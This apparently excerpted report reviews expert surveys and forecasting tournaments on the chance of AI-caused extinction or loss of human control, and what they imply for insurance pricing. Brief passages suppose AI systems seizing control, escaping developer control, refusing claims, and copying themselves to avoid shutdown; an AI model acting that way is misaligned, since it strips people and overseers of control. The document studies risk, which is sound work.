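Existential risk also includes disasters that leave people alive. Survivors of a lasting collapse of civilization would badly need compensation, but insurance could not replace the goods the economy no longer produced. Suppose the world economy makes 100 units of goods a year, a disaster cuts this to 10, and everyone holds a policy that promises to restore output to 80. Insurers hold shares and bonds, which are claims on the same ruined economy. Payouts might move some of the 10 units from one survivor to another, but they could not supply the other 70 units promised.

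A collapse in one place could be insured. If one of a hundred equal-sized countries lost 90 percent of its output, the other 99 could replace the whole loss by giving up less than 1 percent of theirs. A worldwide collapse is uninsurable because it leaves nobody unaffected to cover the loss. People could still prepare by storing food, seeds and simple tools. Ehrlich and Becker would call this self-insurance, and it works without a solvent insurer because the goods already exist when the disaster comes.

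Lasting loss of human control is harder to classify, because people, money and a productive economy might all remain. If AI systems took control and left people poor, they would value extra money and would have wanted cover. But a claim would depend on courts and banks that people no longer controlled, and the AI systems could refuse to pay. If people were prosperous but powerless, a payout might be possible but of little use. By Cook and Graham's rule, someone with plenty to spend has no reason to insure against a loss of self-government that money cannot reverse.

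A gradual loss of control to AI systems would also be hard to write into a contract. Insurers need to know when a loss happened, but people might hand over decisions one at a time for years, with no single day on which they lost control. The policy might expire before everyone agreed that the loss was permanent.

An insurer could avoid some of these difficulties by paying out earlier, for example when an AI system has run outside its developer's control for more than 48 hours. Courts and banks would still be working, and the policy could state a fixed sum. The payment would compensate people for the smaller incident, but it would help prevent permanent loss of control only if they spent it on stopping the system while they still could.

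## What do surveys of AI researchers say about catastrophe and extinction?

In the newest large survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, about half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. AI Impacts is a research project led by Katja Grace, who has run the survey four times since 2016. It published these results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face breach.

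Grace's team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The team received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The general question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or a comparable loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Randomly chosen groups answered two other versions of the question. Across all three, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

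AI Impacts cannot tell how much of the 10 percent refers to extinction and how much refers to a loss of power that people survive. Grace suspects that the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents mentioned other disasters when they explained their answers.

### Why the mean is nearly twice the median

A minority of very high answers pulls up the mean. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for the December 2024 survey as 1, 10 and 25 percent, with the highest answers reaching 100 percent. If five researchers answered 0, 1, 10, 25 and 55 percent, their answers would have the same quartiles, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.2 percent. If the highest answer were 95 percent instead, the mean would rise to 26.2 percent and the median would stay at 10.

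Whether to use the mean or the median depends on how much one trusts the high answers. The mean gives every answer equal weight, so someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use it. The median would be the same whether the highest answers were 30 percent or 100 percent, which is a reason to prefer it if one suspects that those answers come from careless or unusually fearful people.

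Grace would not be surprised if many people who entered 0 or 1 percent meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Replacing every 1 percent answer with one in a million would lower the mean by less than a percentage point and leave the median unchanged. But the change would matter to the people who gave those answers, because they could ignore a one-in-a-million risk, while a 1 percent risk would be worth some attention.

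### Four rounds since 2016

The earlier rounds had similar questions but different numbers of respondents. The last column gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of the worst outcomes | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence |
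| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a different question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports how researchers divided probability among five long-run outcomes of such machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability was 5 percent for the worst outcome and 20 percent for the best.

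Respondents might have taken "extremely bad" to mean something far short of extinction, so AI Impacts added explicit questions about extinction and disempowerment in 2022. The median probability was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Grace's team concluded in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that people who answered the older question had not simply been exaggerating lesser disasters.

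Between 2023 and 2024 the median answer to the general question doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few change their minds. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, already gave an answer of at least 10 percent. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the change in the mean is a better guide to how much.

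Most of the worried researchers are not pessimistic about AI overall. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, and that nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Who answers and who doesn't

About 760 people in the latest survey gave a probability of 10 percent or more. That is roughly 4 percent of the number of addresses Grace's team wrote to, so any claim about AI researchers in general depends on the majority who didn't reply thinking much like those who did. The response rate fell from 15 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024.

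Researchers who worry about extinction might be more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the 2023 survey, gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace's team offered respondents money, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.

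Her best evidence is that the median answer was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people. For them, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Only about 10 percent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so campaigners could not have produced the result alone.

This evidence rules out a survey dominated by activists, but a milder bias could remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expect powerful AI soon could have more reason both to worry about it and to answer a survey about it than people who think AI will remain an ordinary tool.

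Some people refuse to take surveys because they dislike the questions. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thought this might account for about a tenth of nonrespondents in 2023. If all of them would have answered zero and the other nonrespondents thought like the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. Grace reports that this percentile was still 5 percent, so objectors on that scale would not have changed the median. The median would be lower only if objectors were far more numerous or many of the other nonrespondents were less worried than the respondents.

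Other differences in response rates skew the results in opposite directions. In 2023, women were a third less likely than average to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was higher.

The 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, interviewed some of these people in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, while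 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and people from safety teams were overrepresented, so the interviews can't replace a representative sample of researchers at these companies.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers from a broad sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The organizers name self-selection as a likely cause of the difference, but they had also changed the question slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and run their poll more than two years later.

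### How much the wording matters

The extinction question has three versions, so it is possible to check whether people answer consistently. The general version has no time limit. The second specifies "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause of the same outcome, and the third adds the words "within the next 100 years". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent for both the general and 100-year versions, and 10 percent for the version about control.

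Taken literally, this cannot be right, because losing control is only one way AI could lead to extinction and so cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. Different groups answered each version of the question, so no single person made this mistake. AI Impacts saw the same gap in 2022 and suggested that it might be due to chance in who received which question, because the median was so close to the divide between people who answer 5% and people who answer 10%. Naming a cause may also make extinction easier to imagine.

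Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

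His objection to that assumption is fair for the older question about good and bad outcomes, which requires respondents to assume that such machines will exist even if they doubt it. The three questions about extinction refer only to future AI, so respondents with that doubt can answer zero. The median answers to those three questions were about the same as the median for the older one, which suggests that the assumption made little difference. Grace also notes that half the respondents had to consider everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

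More seriously, people may not mean anything precise by 5 percent. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group gave far lower probabilities of extinction when they were first shown examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude; a full six would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

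Grace thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem for the AI Impacts surveys. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would probably round it to 0 or 1 percent rather than write 5. She knows of only one experiment that found the effect. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to notice a mistake, also gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

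Her argument about rounding works if people have a number in mind and struggle to express it. But some may have no number until someone asks for one, and the question's format could then help create the belief the survey was meant to measure. Such a person could sincerely answer 5 percent on one form and 1 in 20 million on another.

### Are AI researchers the right people to ask?

AI researchers know a great deal about how models work and how quickly they improve. But for AI to cause extinction, there would have to be more than a technical failure. Companies would have to release or lose control of a dangerous system, and governments and ordinary people would have to fail to stop it. A researcher who designs image-recognition software has no special training in how states behave in a crisis or how a disease spreads.

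Researchers' forecasts about AI itself are also inconsistent. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. Such machines should be able to do every job, but the researchers' even-odds date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later. In the 2023 survey, the gap was 69 years.

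Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the surveys show that people were wrong to assume, as many once did, that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Second, governments must decide how strictly to control AI, and any decision relies on some guess about the danger. Thousands of fairly well-informed guesses may be better than one official's unstated guess.

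The first argument is stronger. Many experts report some danger, which is enough to refute the claim that they see none, even if all their estimates are inaccurate. Her second argument works only if the average guess is better than what policymakers would otherwise use, and no survey can establish that about an event with no precedent.

Expertise might also bias people toward optimism, because few choose a career in something they expect to do harm. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts' optimism may be justified, but it makes AI researchers' fears hard to dismiss as prejudice against the technology.

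*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent. The models learned from human writing, which probably includes news of these surveys, so their agreement with the surveyed researchers adds little independent evidence.

### Smaller surveys in 2026

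Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible.

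These answers are much more recent than those from AI Impacts, but the sample is small. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 researchers at random, a result of 40 percent would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The survey also followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and the news may have influenced some answers. A person can also find an event "plausible" and still think it unlikely.

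The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction by 2050, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought it was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that nobody knew enough to give an estimate. Surveys that require a number can miss this last view, because someone who has no idea may enter 5 or 10 percent to get to the next question.

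Concern about extinction also looks smaller when researchers choose the subject themselves. Portfolio reports that in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 percent, so nonresponse may bias its results more than those of Grace's survey. The two results are compatible, though, because a person can think a disaster has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

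The same ordering appears in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, where 83 percent of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 46 percent thought the same about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

### The chance of a catastrophe by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about disasters that most people would survive. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts from around the world rated 24 risks over three rounds. For each risk, they spread their probabilities over five levels of harm between late 2025 and late 2030. The top three levels include these thresholds:

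| Level of harm | People harmed | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

A harm could also count as catastrophic without deaths or financial loss, for example if democracy collapsed worldwide. If organizations and governments continued as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of reaching the catastrophic level. They gave the highest probability, 21.5 percent, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or self-replication, and 16.6 percent to reckless competition between developers or states.

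The experts also estimated the risks if people took practical steps to reduce them. They still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. They put all 24 risks above 5 percent.

Adding these probabilities together would be a mistake because the categories overlap heavily. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent likely. But the chance of at least one of the experts' catastrophes could be as low as 21.5 percent if they were all the same few events under different names.

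The definition also combines losses of very different sizes. At the usual $10 million per life, a million deaths would be worth $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. That threshold is less than half of what natural disasters cost the world in 2025. An expert could give a high probability of catastrophe because they predict a costly series of cyberattacks, without expecting anything close to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds might not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to measure.

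They also caution that 10 percent is only a reference point for comparing risks, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. Their range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so the true chance could be well outside it if the panel as a whole is wrong.

The three rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but they can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. People willing to rate 24 AI risks three times probably take those risks more seriously than the average AI researcher does. Trout is one of the study's many co-authors, and Saeri and colleagues thank his AIUC colleague Rajiv Dattani for taking part as an expert. Their commercial interest in AI risk could have little effect on the panel's average, which would rise by only 0.7 points even if both sat on the panel and answered 100 percent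 instead of zero.

### Why these answers don't give insurers a price

The AI Impacts and Svenska Dagbladet figures concern extinction and comparable losses of human power, which no insurer could usefully cover at any probability. The Delphi study is more relevant to insurers, because most of the people harmed would survive and could make claims. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which losses an insurance policy would cover. Their severe level also stops at $10 billion and their catastrophic level starts at $100 billion, which leaves out the range that matters most to private insurers, since Trout and colleagues expect private cover to run out at about $50 billion.

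An insurer that took a 10 percent chance over five years at face value would put the annual chance at about 2.1 percent, so a $100 billion loss would have an expected cost of about $2.1 billion a year. To set a premium, the insurer would still need to know how much of the $100 billion its customers could claim. If AI put 2 million people out of work and each lost $50,000 in wages, the losses would total $100 billion, but their former employers' property and liability policies would probably pay nothing. A cyberattack that did as much damage could bring tens of billions of dollars in claims within weeks.

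## What do forecasting panels say, and how good is their record?

Unlike most surveys, which record researchers' first answers, forecasting tournaments give people time to study a question, require them to explain their reasons, and score their answers when possible. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments.

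The experts and superforecasters worked through 59 questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the task, forecasting alone at first and then in separate online teams for each group. Later the institute brought the two groups together to argue. It paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and for correctly guessing the other participants' forecasts.

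A catastrophe, in the tournament's rules, meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
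| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 experts gave figures, compared with 88 superforecasters. Both the experts and the less worried superforecasters thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors who could still make a claim. Judging by the median forecasts for 2100, extinction makes up about a quarter of the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe and about a sixth of the superforecasters'. This comparison is rough because the medians may come from different people.

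Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this may be because an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors. Although the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

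### Four months of argument

Neither group persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed because the correct answers would not be known soon. As evidence, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

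Participants offer more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the arguments were spread too thinly across 59 questions and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, others said that replies could take more than a week and that many people's notes were hasty. A longer debate about fewer questions might have changed more minds. However, a smaller follow-up study of people who disagreed about AI still ended with one side at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

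The experts who took part may also have been unusual. One commenter notes that 51 percent of them dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. Another, quoting the full report, says that about 42 percent of experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. This is a good reason not to treat the experts' 3 percent estimate as the opinion of AI experts in general. It doesn't show that they were wrong, because some people join the movement after concluding that the risk is high.

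### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The 2 percent falls between the superforecasters' 0.73 percent and the AI experts' 5 percent in the 2022 tournament, but the two surveys asked different people, so this doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind.

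Panelists' forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In a May and June 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
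| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panelists also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent. Superforecasters therefore don't give low probabilities on every question about AI.

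These two thresholds are far apart. At the usual $10 million per life, 50 deaths would count as a $500 million loss, which private insurers could easily cover. A single bad transport accident might cause that many. The 62 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about disasters that would exhaust the insurance market.

It does, however, provide a check on the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. LEAP experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies about a 16 percent chance overall by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5 percent by late 2030, to a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, even though its death threshold was 20,000 times as high. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but the two panels probably also disagree about the danger itself.

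Both are less worried than some people who build the technology. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, as Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each week every model searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. This agrees with the LEAP experts' forecasts, but the models can read those forecasts online and may be partly repeating them.

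### When advanced AI arrives is a separate question

People often confuse forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with forecasts of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly nonphysical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does reach that agreement before 2100, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

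People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, while the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and under this assumption it was still six times as high.

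### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known, out of 172 (a count that presumably treats each part of a question separately). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

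| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would favor the experts by about 65 to one, but that would overstate the evidence, because all four results reflect language models improving faster than people expected.

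The experts lose this advantage when other subjects are included. On carbon capture, they were further off than the superforecasters. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so these results don't show that experts are generally better at predicting technology.

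Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though it didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend. The median's greater accuracy is some reason to prefer it to the opinion of any one famous person.

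LEAP experts seem to have repeated the mistake of 2022 by underestimating AI progress. In late 2025 they forecast that the best AI model would score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

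That conclusion rests on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a comment on the article. The best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had already solved three different problems.

A second result is similar. In spring 2026 the institute asked experts about a measure by METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast could still be right, but only if progress nearly stopped for seven months.

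If the experts underestimate AI progress, they may also underestimate harm. Someone who trusts their judgment of the danger but expects much faster progress can use their estimate for the rapid scenario, in which the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 5 percent instead of 2. That is a large adjustment to base on two tests, though, because the rapid scenario requires AI to match the best humans at nearly everything, including physical work, by 2030.

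### Why a good record may not carry over to extinction

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy is no reason to prefer either the 3 percent forecast or the 0.38 percent one.

Forecasters do well on ordinary questions partly because they can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. For a pandemic, they can count past pandemics. Astral Codex Ten observes that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data and diverged on events that had never happened. The count for human extinction by AI is zero, but it would be zero whatever the risk was, because an extinction would leave no one to count it.

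The success of the algorithm that assumes no change illustrates the problem. Applied to extinction, it would predict every year that humanity will survive. Its record would be perfect until the year it was wrong, whether the yearly risk was one in a million or one in a hundred.

Waiting doesn't help much either. The usual way to test a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent were equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, those 78 years of evidence should lower that person's probability that the experts were right only from 50 percent to 49.3 percent.

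Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, has tried to score long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome, using a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes how accurate forecasters split into teams and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organizers can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. If each team expects the other to work hard and be honest, its best strategy is to do the same.

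In the 2022 tournament, the fifth of participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100. The median in this group was 0.088 percent among superforecasters and 0.24 percent among AI experts, compared with 3 percent for AI experts overall. But the group included only five AI experts, too few for a reliable result. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. If they all share a mistake, they can still score well by predicting each other's mistaken forecasts.

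AI forecasters have the same limitation. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But about a year earlier, the institute found them significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Nobody has yet shown how far their skill extends to very unusual questions, such as those about extinction.

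Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of extinction are guesses that look more scientific than they are because they include numbers. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their objection is strong for extinction forecasts but weaker for forecasts of disasters that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, because forecasters will eventually find out whether they were right about those. Forecasts of these smaller disasters are also more useful to insurers.

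### What the disagreement is worth in dollars

To use any of these forecasts, an insurer must turn a probability over many decades into one for a single year. If *P* is the chance over *T* years and the risk is the same every year,

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>.

In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2 percent, and experts put it at about 12 percent. Spread over 75 years, those forecasts amount to yearly chances of about 0.03 percent (1 in 3,700) and 0.17 percent (1 in 590). If the catastrophe left survivors and cost $500 billion, the expected cost would be about $135 million a year by the superforecasters' estimate and $850 million by the experts'.

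An insurer that kept the whole $500 billion ready would charge almost the same premium under either estimate. With the $40 billion yearly charge for capital from the earlier example, the premium would be $40.1 billion by one estimate and $40.9 billion by the other. The disagreement matters much more to a reinsurer that takes a small share of the risk and needs little extra capital for it, because most of its price is the expected loss, which could be wrong by a factor of six.

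The example uses probabilities for the death of a tenth of humanity, which would cost far more than $500 billion. Many lesser catastrophes would also cost at least $500 billion, so each group should give a loss of that size a higher probability than the one used here. The expected costs are therefore best read as minimums.

Nor did either group think the risk was the same every year. Their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply these yearly expected costs for the same $500 billion loss:

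| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2022 to 2030 | $6 million | $220 million |
| 2031 to 2050 | $180 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2051 to 2100 | $140 million | $760 million |

Insurers usually sell policies for one year at a time, so they now need the figures in the first row, where the two groups differ by a factor of 35. The LEAP experts' more recent forecast of 0.3 percent by 2030 comes to about $330 million a year, which is higher than either group's figure. An insurer that had set its price in 2022 using the superforecasters' median would be charging about a fiftieth of what the LEAP forecast implies.

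## Why do experts disagree about extinction from AI?

In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and paid them to work out why. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the institute expected to put it above 10 percent. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

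For eight weeks the two groups argued over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The rules defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants wrote on a forum and met people from the opposite side in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view.

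The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but the debate accounts for little of that drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out one of the worried group's arguments, that survival requires many things to go right.

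### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. The two groups and the organizers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the best ones. Several concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want. The table gives the median answers. The two groups' initial estimates of this risk were 25 percent and 0.1 percent.

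| Possible event by 2030 | Worried: chance of the event | Worried: risk by 2100 if it happens | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk by 2100 if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
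| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
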